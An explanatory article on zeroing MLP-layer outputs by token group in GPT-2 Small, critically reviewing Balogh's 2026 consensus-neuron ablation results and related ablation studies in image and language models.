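# Ablating MLP layers by token group to test whether neuron structure matters for perplexity

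## Transformer layers, neurons and perplexity

A transformer language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Researchers who study the inside of these models often look for patterns among the neurons, small units that respond to some tokens and stay near zero on others. To test whether a pattern affects the model's predictions, they can switch off part of the model, group tokens according to the pattern, and compare how much the predictions worsen for each group.

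In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) identified seven neurons in the last MLP layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small that fire on most tokens and tend to fall silent together on unusual ones. When he set that layer's output to zero, perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) rose by 43.3% at tokens where all seven neurons were silent and by 10.1% at tokens where all seven fired. It is less clear what this shows about the seven neurons themselves, because the intervention removed the output of 3,072 neurons at once.

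### The residual stream, attention and the MLP layer

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Researchers number the layers from 0 to 11. At every token position, the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers. This vector starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token (its embedding) and one for its position in the text. Each layer contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, and each of these computes a vector of 768 numbers and adds it to the running one.

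*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. By the end of GPT-2 Small, it is the sum of the embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several parallel heads. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, uses them to average vectors from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. In "The cat that chased the dogs was", a head can carry information about "cat" to the position of "was", where it helps predict a singular continuation.

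An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, applies the same function to each position separately. Its output can still depend on context because, as Arora (2022) points out in *Some intuitions about transformers*, the layer works on whatever the attention heads below it have already brought to that position. A neuron may therefore fire at one occurrence of "the" and not at the next, so a "token group" in this kind of test is a group of occurrences in running text, not a list of words.

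A companion paper suggests that the word itself may predict little about the damage from altering an MLP layer. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced MLP layers of the larger GPT-2 Medium with a fitted linear map and measured how much worse the model predicted at each position. Thirteen features of the token and its surroundings, such as its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation at the three layers for which he gives figures. That experiment used a different model and a milder intervention than zeroing, so it doesn't tell us how well word identity would predict the damage in GPT-2 Small.

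### The output as a sum over neurons

An MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the 768-number residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step called LayerNorm. The matrix W_in has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, so multiplying by it and adding the bias b_in turns the 768 numbers into 3,072. The function GELU then acts on each of these separately. W_out, with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, brings the result back to 768 numbers, and the model adds a second bias, b_out. The two matrices and two biases hold about 4.7 million learned numbers per layer, roughly two-thirds of the layer's total.

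GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged (3 becomes 2.996) and turns large negative inputs into almost zero (−3 becomes −0.004). In between it curves smoothly, with 1 becoming 0.84 and −1 becoming −0.16. This curve matters because without GELU the layer's two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix, and the 3,072 intermediate numbers would add nothing beyond what one linear map can do.

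A neuron is one of those 3,072 intermediate numbers, taken after GELU, and its value at a given token is its activation. The model has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers. Activations are continuous, so calling a neuron "on" or "off" requires a cut-off. Balogh counts a neuron as on, or firing, when its activation exceeds 0.1.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector. So the layer's output can take another form, with a_i for the activation of neuron i and w_i for column i of W_out:

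MLP(x) = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_3072 w_3072 + b_out

Each neuron has a fixed output vector of 768 numbers. The input affects only how much of that vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues (2021), whose account Balogh uses, call the neuron's row of W_in a key, which matches certain inputs, and its output vector a value, which the neuron adds when the key matches.

Setting one neuron's activation to zero removes a single term, a_i w_i, from the sum and leaves the other 3,071 unchanged. Setting the whole layer's output to zero removes all 3,072 terms and also the bias b_out, which is the same at every token regardless of which neurons fire. Strong firing does not always produce a large effect, because contributions can cancel. If one neuron has activation 2 and output vector v, and another has activation 2 and output vector −v, together they add nothing to the sum.

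### From the last layer to the next token

After layer 11 adds its MLP output, the residual stream passes through a final LayerNorm. This subtracts the average of the 768 numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

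Everything up to the final LayerNorm is addition, so each layer's contribution can be treated as separate. The final LayerNorm makes this slightly inexact because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector, so removing one layer's output rescales everything that remains. Elhage and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their equations because it can merge into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That is a reasonable simplification for describing small attention-only models, but when someone removes the last MLP layer and measures the change in probabilities, the measurement includes the effect of this variable scaling.

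### Loss and perplexity

At each position in a real text, the model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss, measured in nats, is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss over a set of tokens.

Suppose the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5 at one position, 0.2 at a second and 0.01 at a third. The losses are 0.693, 1.609 and 4.605 nats. Their mean is 2.303, and the exponential of the mean is the perplexity, 10. This means the model did as well, on average, as if it had spread its probability evenly over ten candidate tokens at each position. None of the three probabilities was actually 0.1, and the third token alone accounts for two-thirds of the total loss.

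Perplexity depends on the unit over which the loss is averaged. Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 37.50 for the smallest GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while Balogh reports 32.3 for the same model on text from the same collection. The two figures are compatible because Radford and colleagues divided the total loss by the number of units in the original benchmark, whereas Balogh averaged over GPT-2's own tokens, which are often only parts of words. Perplexities for a model with and without its MLP layer are comparable when both runs use the same text and the same unit, as Balogh's do.

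### Watching a neuron and removing it

Recording when a neuron fires does not show whether the firing affects the model's output. Another neuron may cancel its contribution, or several neurons may carry the same information, so that removing any one of them would barely affect the loss. To measure the effect of a component, researchers run the model twice on the same text, change that component in the second run, and compare the losses. Because nothing else differs between the runs, any difference in loss results from that change.

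Ablation is the most common intervention of this sort. It replaces a component's output with a value that carries less information about the input, or none. Zero is the simplest of several values in use.

Researchers studying image networks had already disputed how a unit's responses relate to the effect of removing it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity score. They took the unit's mean activation on the class of images that activated it most, subtracted its mean activation on all other classes, and divided the difference by the sum of the two means. Scores range from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured the rise in test loss.

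In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity score and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no clear relationship. If selective units were the most important, both correlations should have been clearly positive.

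Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed with the overall result but thought that the average hid large losses in individual classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. With 365 classes, even a large loss in two or three of them barely changes overall accuracy. Across units, selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-hit class fairly well, though it predicted overall damage poorly.

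The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, but chance wouldn't explain why removing the bed unit lowers accuracy on bedrooms, or why removing a unit that responds to waterfalls halved accuracy on the waterfall class. This is the clearest precedent for measuring damage by token group, because an average over all tokens can miss an effect that falls on a few.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. If ten units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little, and an experimenter who removes units one at a time will wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raise this objection to single-unit studies in general, including Morcos's own. Amjad and colleagues had confirmed Morcos's single-unit result, but found that selectivity seemed to help when they removed many units together ("mildly", according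 to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020)).

Leavitt and Morcos also note that removing a unit shows how a trained network performs without something it learned to rely on, but not whether the network needed to learn it that way. So they added a term to the training loss that penalises or rewards selectivity. In one image network they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and in another, reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network worse. How far these results for image classes apply to neurons in a language model is an open question. The language results they review are mixed. Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing others, while Donnelly and Roegiest got equivocal results when they removed a well-known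 "sentiment neuron".

Individual units are not always dispensable. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 language models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would wreck prediction. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, setting five of them to zero raised perplexity on WikiText-103 from 10.88 to about 1.5 million. They count over a billion neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters, so their "neuron" is evidently a broader category than the hidden entries of MLP layers. They also chose neurons by how much damage removal does, whereas Balogh chose his seven by when they fire and then removed the whole layer containing them.

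## The neuron pattern found in GPT-2 Small

Balogh wanted to know at which tokens an MLP layer's output depends on GELU, its nonlinear step, and at which tokens a single linear map would give nearly the same result. He found the seven neurons through this comparison rather than by first looking for neurons that fire together, so the way he sorted the tokens affects what the pattern can mean.

### Sorting tokens by what a linear map misses

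He ran text from WikiText-103 through GPT-2 Small and recorded each MLP layer's input x and output y at every token. For each layer he then fitted the linear map Wx + b that comes closest to y over the whole sample, where "closest" means the smallest sum of squared errors. At each token the map leaves a remainder:

δ = y − (Wx + b)

A token's nonlinearity is the norm of this vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Across the 12 layers, average nonlinearity is lowest at layer 1 (8.2) and highest at layer 11 (44.1).

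An example with single numbers illustrates the measure. Suppose a function gives 0, 0, 0 and 4 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best straight line is 1.2x − 0.8, which misses by 0.8, −0.4, −1.6 and 1.2. The largest miss is at the input 2, where the function gives 0. So a token's nonlinearity depends on the rest of the sample as well as on the token, and common kinds of token shift the fit towards their own values.

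A large remainder also may not matter for prediction, since part of it may lie in directions that barely change the scores of likely next tokens. For GPT-2 Medium, Balogh used the rise in loss instead, and the two measures could rank the same tokens quite differently.

### Seven neurons that fall silent together

For layer 11, Balogh counted how often each of the 3,072 neurons fired on the 25% of tokens with the smallest remainders and on the 5% with the largest. The table lists the eight neurons whose firing rates differed most between the two groups. Its last two columns are calculated from his counts of how often each of the other neurons fires at the same token as N2123.

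| Neuron | Lowest 25% by nonlinearity | Highest 5% | All tokens | Tokens where N2123 fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N2123 | 0.4% | 80.7% | 11% | 100% |
| N2 | 99.1% | 26.1% | 78% | 32% |
| N2361 | 93.2% | 22.6% | 72% | 39% |
| N2460 | 86.1% | 19.8% | 79% | 25% |
| N2928 | 80.4% | 16.2% | 87% | 33% |
| N1831 | 79.9% | 17.7% | 69% | 15% |
| N1245 | 82.3% | 20.8% | 79% | 22% |
| N2600 | 74.7% | 16.1% | 57% | 40% |

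Seven of the eight neurons, which Balogh calls consensus neurons, fire on most tokens but much less often on the most nonlinear ones. N2123, which he calls the exception handler, does the reverse.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already studied N2123 in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, as one of six "entropy neurons" in the same layer. These neurons change how confident the model is more than which token it favours. They picked the six from the model's weights, without looking at which tokens activated them. When they gave the model a passage twice in a row, N2123's average activation changed noticeably on the second pass, so it responds to repetition as well as to whatever Balogh's sorting picked up.

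Balogh next counted how many of the seven consensus neurons fire at each token. This count, from 0/7 to 7/7, is the consensus level, and it divides his sample of about 500,000 tokens as follows.

| Consensus level | Average norm of MLP output | N2123 fires | Share of sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0/7 | 194.1 | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| 1/7 | 155.5 | 83.6% | 3.8% |
| 2/7 | 126.1 | 56.5% | 3.8% |
| 3/7 | 102.4 | 24.4% | 5.2% |
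| 4/7 | 88.6 | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| 5/7 | 82.3 | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| 6/7 | 76.2 | 1.4% | 29.2% |
| 7/7 | 70.0 | 0.5% | 25.9% |

N2123's firing rate and the output norm both fall at every step. Balogh resampled the tokens 10,000 times, and the steady fall appeared in every resample. This rules out an accident of token sampling, but it doesn't account for how he chose the neurons.

The counts also show that the seven neurons tend to fire together and be silent together. This is the strongest part of the pattern, though he doesn't emphasise it. If the neurons fired independently at the rates in the first table, all seven would be silent at about 23 of the 500,000 tokens, but they are all silent at 11,358. All seven would fire at about 12% of tokens, but he observed 26%.

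The fall in output norm is less surprising, because the choice of neurons made some link between the consensus level and the norm likely. Balogh picked these neurons because their firing separates small remainders from large ones, and a token with a large remainder tends to have a large output too.

### How close the neurons come to on and off

Balogh describes the neurons as nearly binary switches. He repeated the count with five cut-offs from 0.01 to 1.0. N2123's firing rate fell as the consensus level rose at every cut-off, but the gap between 0/7 and 7/7 shrank from 96.4 percentage points at the lowest cut-off to 23.0 at the highest.

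The same check shows that the consensus neurons are not very switch-like, since a neuron with two clean states would have few values in between. On average, their activations exceed 0.1 at 74.5% of tokens, 0.5 at 50.9% and 1.0 at 23.4%, so about half fall between 0.1 and 1.0. N2123 is closer to a switch, exceeding 0.1 at 11.3% of tokens and 1.0 at 6.2%.

He also tested whether reducing activations to on or off loses information. A classifier using eight neurons, seven of them from outside the consensus group, picked out the most nonlinear quarter of tokens with 79.2% accuracy from on/off values and 78.8% from full activations. But answering "no" every time would be right for 75% of tokens, so this comparison could show only a small loss. Full activations were better at predicting the norm of the layer's output, explaining 36% of the variation compared with 22% for on/off values.

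### The claim of mutual exclusivity

Balogh reports that N2123 is "93–98% mutually exclusive" with each consensus neuron and compares the relation to a hard IF/ELSE. The measure behind the claim is

exclusivity = 1 − (tokens where both neurons fire) / (tokens where at least one fires)

For N2123 and N2, both fire at 18,259 tokens and at least one fires at 429,427, which gives 95.7%.

The high exclusivity score comes mostly from the neurons' firing rates. N2123 fires at 11.3% of tokens and N2 at 78.3%. If they fired independently, both would fire at 8.85% of tokens (0.113 × 0.783), at least one would fire at 80.75%, and exclusivity would be 89%. Even if they overlapped as much as possible, with N2123 firing only where N2 also fires, the score would be about 86%. With these two rates, the score can only range from about 86% to 100%.

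The raw counts are more informative. If the two neurons fired independently, both would fire at about 44,200 tokens, but Balogh found 18,259, or 59% fewer. N2 fires at 84% of the tokens where N2123 is silent and at 32% of those where it fires. That is a strong negative association, but the two neurons fire together too often to be opposite branches of an IF/ELSE. N2123 also fires when some of the seven consensus neurons are active, and about a third of its firings come at tokens where three or more of them fire.

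### Random neurons and an untrained network

Any search through 3,072 neurons will find some that look special, so Balogh compared his eight with 1,000 random sets. Each set had seven neurons that fire on more than half of tokens and one that fires on 1% to 10%, and he repeated the analysis on each set.

None of the sets matched the 94-point fall in N2123's firing rate; the largest fall was 53.5 points. Ten sets had a higher ratio between the output norms at 0/7 and 7/7 than the real neurons, whose ratio is 2.77. Average exclusivity was higher in 220 sets than the real neurons' 95.8%, and Balogh accepts that high exclusivity is partly a result of the firing rates.

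The comparison still favours the real neurons, because he chose them for having the largest shifts in the whole layer and picked the other sets at random. A fairer test would search for the best eight neurons under some unrelated sorting of the tokens and measure how steep a gradient they produce. The gap between 94 and 53.5 points is wide enough that selection may not explain all of it, but a comparison with random sets can't show how much it explains.

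His other control used a GPT-2 Small with random, untrained weights. At every consensus level, N2123 fired on about 78% of tokens and the output norm was the same. This shows that the pattern comes from training, not from GELU or the layer's shape alone. Exclusivity in the untrained network still averaged 81.7%, which is further evidence that a high exclusivity score means little.

### Where the April sequel disagrees

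A month later, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) re-examined the same layer, eight neurons and collection of text, and several of the basic figures changed.

| | March paper | April sequel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule for firing | GELU output above 0.1 | Absolute value of GELU output above 0.1 |
| N2123 above 0.1 | 11.3% of tokens | 70.9% of tokens |
| N2123 above 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| Firing rates of the consensus neurons | 57% to 87% | 79% to 91% |
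| Tokens at 0/7 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Tokens at 7/7 | 26% | 38% |

Part of the change comes from the rule for counting a neuron as firing. GELU turns inputs between roughly −1.5 and −0.25 into outputs below −0.1. The March paper counted a neuron with such an output as silent, while the April paper counts it as firing. A token at which all seven neurons have an activation of −0.15 would therefore be at 0/7 in the March paper and 7/7 in the April paper.

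The rule can't explain every difference between the papers, though. They give different figures for N2123 above 1.0, 6.2% and 11.3%, even though negative values play no part there. The sequel also describes a large cluster of N2123 activations near 0.3. These can't be negative, because GELU never goes below about −0.17, and the March rule would have counted positive ones as firing. The 11.3% figure appears in both papers with different cut-offs, so one paper may give the wrong cut-off. Balogh has released code for both, and rerunning it could settle the matter.

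The exclusivity claim does not hold under the April rule. If N2123 fires on 70.9% of tokens and N2 on 88.4%, the two must fire together on at least 59.3%, so exclusivity can't exceed 41%. It couldn't reach 50% for any of the seven. To recover the earlier pattern, Balogh defines N2123's exceptional state as an activation above 1.0, a cut-off he chose at the low point between two clusters of values.

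The seven neurons still tend to be silent together after the change. If they fired independently at the April rates, all seven would be silent at fewer than one of the 204,800 sampled tokens on average. He found 206 such tokens.

The two papers also describe the tokens differently. In the March paper, the 0/7 tokens are function words such as "a", "the" and "to", whose next token is highly predictable. In the April paper, paragraph breaks and rare word fragments make up 27% of the 0/7 group, while punctuation and function words dominate at 7/7. The April paper also reports that, before the last MLP layer acts, the model's top candidate has an average probability of 0.057 at 0/7 and 0.249 at 7/7, so the next token is harder to predict at 0/7. Since the two rules pick out different tokens, both descriptions could be accurate. If they are, "0/7" refers to a different group in each paper, and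 results from one don't carry over to the other.

The account of how Balogh chose the seven neurons also changed. The sequel lists three criteria, including firing on more than 75% of all tokens, but N2361, N1831 and N2600 fall short of that threshold in the March counts.

The papers also differ on whether the pattern is confined to the last layer. In March, Balogh found some version of it in six of the 12 layers. In April, he reported nothing comparable before layer 11, based on an automated search for neurons that fire at nearly the same tokens as each layer's exception neuron. But the search is weak evidence that the other layers lack the pattern, because it also missed the known neurons in layer 11. The closest overlap it found there was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means identical firing, while the neurons he already knew about reached 0.998.

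### What the neurons can and cannot do within the layer

Balogh calls N2123 a "consensus monitor" that detects when the seven consensus neurons fail to agree and then triggers the full computation. This cannot be literally true, because all 3,072 neurons in the MLP layer compute their activations in parallel from the same input x, and none receives anything from another neuron in the layer. N2123 therefore cannot detect what the consensus neurons are doing or switch on the rest. Balogh himself notes that every neuron computes its activation at every token.

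The association must therefore come from x. At certain tokens, earlier layers add something to the residual stream that gives the seven neurons low inputs and N2123 a high one, and the same property of x may determine how many of the other 3,064 neurons fire. The consensus level would then be a good indicator of what kind of input the layer has received, even though the seven neurons would not be responsible for what the layer does with it.

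At 0/7 tokens, the layer's output is largest, but under the March rule each of the seven neurons has an activation between −0.17 and 0.1. Unless their output vectors are unusually long, they add little to the sum, and most of the output has to come from other neurons. The sequel identifies some of these. Where N2123's activation is above 1.0, it and four neurons that fire with it account for 54% of the norm of the output from the layer's exception path.

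## Removing the layer's output for chosen tokens

Balogh set the last MLP layer's whole output to zero at the tokens of each consensus level and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. This tested whether the layer matters more at some levels than at others.

### The procedure

1. Cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and run the intact model on each one.
2. At every position t, record the activations of the seven consensus neurons and the loss on token t+1.
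3. Count how many of the seven activations exceed 0.1 to get the consensus level of position t.
4. Pick a level, such as 0/7. The positions at that level form the mask.
5. Run the model again on the same text. At each position in the mask, replace the MLP layer's 768-number output with zeros before the model adds it to the residual stream. Leave all other positions alone.
6. Record the new loss on token t+1 at each position in the mask.
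7. Compute the level's perplexity from the intact losses over the mask, and again from the new losses. The result is the percentage rise from the first to the second.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for the other levels.

The model reads a fixed text and never continues from its own predictions, so a bad prediction at one position doesn't change the words that follow.

The level at position t comes from the neurons' activations there, but the loss at position t measures how well the model predicts token t+1. In "The capital of France", the level at "of" depends on the activations at "of", while the loss depends on the probability the model gives to "France". A large rise at 0/7 therefore means that the model has become worse at predicting the tokens that follow 0/7 tokens. The losses for predicting the 0/7 tokens themselves count towards the preceding token's level.

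The last token of each sequence has a level but no next token to predict, so it has no loss. Balogh's 499,712 tokens make 488 sequences, which leaves 499,224 losses.

| Consensus level | Rise in perplexity | Perplexity, intact model | Perplexity, MLP output zero | Positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0/7 | 43.3% | 5.4 | 7.7 | 11,351 |
| 1/7 | 32.6% | 7.3 | 9.7 | 19,110 |
| 2/7 | 31.6% | 12.2 | 16.1 | 19,121 |
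| 3/7 | 26.7% | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26,169 |
| 4/7 | 19.1% | 19.5 | 23.3 | 52,994 |
| 5/7 | 17.6% | 39.1 | 46.0 | 95,194 |
| 6/7 | 14.7% | 49.3 | 56.5 | 145,927 |
| 7/7 | 10.1% | 39.5 | 43.5 | 129,358 |
| All | 16.9% | 32.3 | 37.7 | 499,224 |

Removing the layer's output raises perplexity at every level from 0/7 to 7/7, and the percentage rise shrinks with each step up. The groups start from very different perplexities, so the same percentage rise would be a different absolute rise in each group.

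Balogh attributes the low starting perplexity at 0/7 to the predictable tokens that follow function words. This is a little odd, because many different words can follow "the", whereas "the" itself is often easy to guess. If the code had mistakenly paired each level with the loss one position earlier, function words would show a low perplexity because they are easy to guess themselves.

The token counts suggest that he paired them correctly. Subtracting the table's counts from the full group sizes shows that the 488 missing positions were spread over all eight levels, from 7 at 0/7 to 155 at 7/7, much like the whole sample. The last tokens of arbitrarily cut sequences should be spread this way. The mistaken pairing would have dropped the first token of each sequence instead, and those tokens would probably have been less typical because the model reads them with no context. This evidence is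 indirect, and checking his code would be better.

### Why the last layer is a special case

Following the steps literally takes nine passes through the text, one with the intact model and one for each of the eight levels. At layer 11, two passes are enough.

Write r_t for the residual stream at position t just before the model adds layer 11's MLP output, and m_t for that output. With LN for the final LayerNorm and U for the unembedding matrix, the scores for the next token are

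intact: U · LN(r_t + m_t)

MLP output zero: U · LN(r_t)

Both lines use only values at position t. Layer 11's attention runs before its MLP layer, so r_t is the same in both runs. No attention layer comes afterwards, so zeroing the output at one position doesn't affect any other position. The loss at a given 0/7 position is therefore the same whether the experimenter zeroes the output only there, at all 0/7 positions, or at every position in the text.

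One can therefore zero the layer's output at every position in a single run and sort the losses by level afterwards. If r_t was saved from the intact run, one can skip the zeroed run and apply the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix to r_t directly. Balogh's description suggests that he zeroed one level at a time, but his table would be the same either way.

It also means that the perplexities for the eight levels must combine into the overall figures. Averaging their logarithms, weighted by number of positions, and taking the exponential gives both figures in the bottom row of the table, within rounding error. In an earlier layer, eight separate runs would not generally combine into the figure for removing the layer everywhere.

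Balogh ran this ablation only at layer 11, although his March survey also found some version of the pattern in layers 0 and 7 to 10. Repeating it at layer 7 would require choosing between experiments whose results no longer agree.

### How the damage spreads from earlier layers

If an experimenter zeroes layer 3's MLP output at "cat" in the sentence "The cat that chased the dogs was", the loss at "cat", where the model predicts "that", may rise. The loss at "dogs", where the model predicts "was", may rise too, because attention heads in layers 4 to 11 can carry the altered information from "cat" to "dogs".

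If "cat" and "dogs" belong to different token groups, the result depends on the method. Zeroing the layer's output only for the group that contains "cat", and measuring only there, misses the damage at "dogs". Zeroing the output at every position and sorting the results by group afterwards includes that damage, but counts it under the group that contains "dogs", even though some of it came from zeroing the output at "cat".

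Let L_t(S) be the loss at position t when the experimenter zeroes the layer's output at a set of positions S, and L_t(∅) the loss in the intact model. The total change in loss has two parts:

damage at the ablated positions = sum of L_t(S) − L_t(∅) over positions t in S

damage at other positions = sum of L_t(S) − L_t(∅) over positions t outside S

At layer 11, the second part is always zero. In an earlier layer it can be large, and the first part also includes effects from other positions, because an ablated position attends to ablated positions before it. To isolate the effect of a position's own missing output, the experimenter would have to zero the layer's output at one position per sequence at a time, which takes 1,023 ablated passes over the text for sequences of 1,024 tokens.

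Changing a layer's output at one position can change what later positions read throughout the network. In many models, a large share of attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) zeroed the output of the first MLP layer in LLaMA3 8B at the first token only. The share of heads in each layer that gave this token at least 30% of their attention on average fell from between 85% and 100% to zero, and it stayed at zero through all the later layers. They did not measure the effect on loss.

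GPT-2 may be vulnerable to the same disturbance. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) trace the sink in GPT-2-style models partly to how the first MLP layer transforms the positional encoding. The sink matters up to the end of the network. Balogh reports in the April sequel that the most important attention head in layer 11 gives 45.4% of its weight to the start of the sequence. Zeroing the layer 0 MLP's output at the first position could therefore change predictions hundreds of tokens later, and a table of losses by level would assign that damage to the wrong tokens.

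### Image and text tokens in Gemma-4

Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, ran an experiment on Google's Gemma-4-12B with almost the opposite design to Balogh's. Lee was studying unstable gradients during fine-tuning and wanted to know how much certain MLP layers contribute during inference. The model has 48 layers and takes image patches as tokens alongside the text. In the test task, it receives CT images, with a liver lesion marked in one view, and has to give the lesion's centre and bounding box. A prompt has 2,400 to 3,600 tokens, of which 2,100 to 3,200 come from the images.

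Lee set MLP outputs to zero in groups of three layers, at image tokens, text tokens or all tokens, and measured the mean loss on the correct answers to 80 examples. The intact model's loss was 0.653 nats.

| Tokens | Layers | Change in answer loss (nats) | Examples that got worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 4–6 | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
| Image | 10–12 | +0.082 | 58 of 80 |
| Image | 19–21 | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
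| Text | 19–21 | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |
| All | 19–21 | +0.696 | 80 of 80 |
| Image | 28–30 | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| Image | 40–42 | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |

In layers 19 to 21, zeroing the MLP output for text tokens did about 15 times as much damage as zeroing it for image tokens, although there were far more image tokens. This difference does not by itself show that these layers mainly process text.

But the two figures measure different things. The loss covers only the answer, which contains no image tokens, so zeroing image tokens could affect it only through attention. The text tokens presumably include the answer, so the 0.678 nats combine damage at the positions where Lee measured the loss with damage carried over from the question. Zeroing only the question's text would have made a fairer comparison with the images.

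If Lee had zeroed the MLP output of Gemma-4's final layer at the image tokens, the answer loss could not have changed, because no later attention layer would have read the altered positions. In Balogh's experiment on GPT-2 Small, by contrast, all the damage occurs at the ablated positions.

The results for image tokens also vary greatly with depth. Removing layers 4 to 6 made every answer worse, and so did removing layers 40 to 42, near the end of the network. Removing layers 28 to 30 slightly improved the average. So a finding about whether image tokens need their MLP layers applies only to the layers tested.

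The effects also don't add up as they would in a last layer. Zeroing layers 19 to 21 separately at image tokens and text tokens raised the loss by a total of 0.722 nats, while zeroing both together raised it by 0.696. At image tokens, zeroing layers 19, 20 and 21 one at a time changed the loss by +0.003, −0.058 and −0.002, but zeroing all three raised it by 0.044. These gaps are small, and 80 examples of a single task aren't enough to conclude much about their causes. Lee also cautions that the results don't show that these MLP layers are unused at image tokens in general.

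*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) suggests that damage to later predictions can outweigh damage at a token's own position. It separates a token's role as a target, which the model has to predict, from its role as context for later predictions. When predictable words replaced original tokens in the training text, they did more harm as context than as targets. Leaving the replacements out of the training loss recovered none of the damage, while marking them as unreliable for later predictions recovered about 40%. These proportions may not carry over to ablating a trained model, which is very different from corrupting training data. Still, an experimenter who ablates an early layer and measures the effect only at the chosen positions could miss most of it.

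Ablating a layer at every position hides any differences between token groups. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025), in *PRAGWORLD*, zeroed the MLP layers of Phi-3.5-mini one at a time and measured its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about conversations. Accuracy fell when they removed layer 2, 9 or 16, which they call useful, and rose when they removed layer 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 or 31, which they call harmful.

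For most of these layers, the change could have come from any token in the conversation or the question. But layer 31 is the model's last layer, and the model answers from the final position of the prompt, so zeroing layer 31 throughout the conversation has the same effect on the answer as zeroing it at that one token for each question.

### What the code must get right

Researchers usually ablate part of a model with a hook, a function that the software calls whenever that part runs. The hook can replace the part's input or its output. A hook can go in several places in an MLP layer, and its position affects what it removes.

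| What the hook sets to zero | What the MLP layer still adds to the residual stream |
| --- | --- |
| The layer's input x | W_out · GELU(b_in) + b_out |
| The 3,072 activations after GELU | b_out |
| The layer's 768-number output | Nothing |

The first two leave the same vector behind at every token. Only the third matches the procedure above. A worse mistake is to put the hook on the output of the whole transformer layer. In common implementations, that output is the entire residual stream, so setting it to zero erases the embedding and everything that all 12 layers have added.

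The experimenter must decide whether to remove the output bias b_out along with the neurons. In March, Balogh zeroed the layer's entire output, including the bias. In April, Balogh zeroed groups of named neurons and assigned the bias to the remaining neurons, so it stayed in place. Both choices are reasonable, but the difference between the March figure for the whole layer and an April figure for some of its neurons includes the effect of the bias. Comparing consensus levels doesn't cancel that effect either, because removing the same vector can change the next-token probabilities much more at one token than at another.

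The mask should come from the intact run. When the experimenter ablates a single layer, that layer's neurons have the same activations in both runs, because the model computes them before the hook takes effect. Even then, code that reads the consensus neurons after zeroing the 3,072 activations will get zero for all of them and put every ablated token at 0/7.

The danger is greater when removing the output of several layers. Removing layer 19's output changes the input to layer 20, so neurons there may fire at different tokens. If the code redefines the group during the second run, the group may no longer contain the same positions. Lee didn't face this problem, because whether a token belongs to an image or to the text depends only on the prompt.

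A hook in the wrong place can still produce believable results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examines this problem for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins them into a vector of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix. To remove one head, the hook must zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication. Huang found existing code that zeroed 64 numbers afterward, when each number can contain contributions from every head, so the code removed an arbitrary slice of the combined output.

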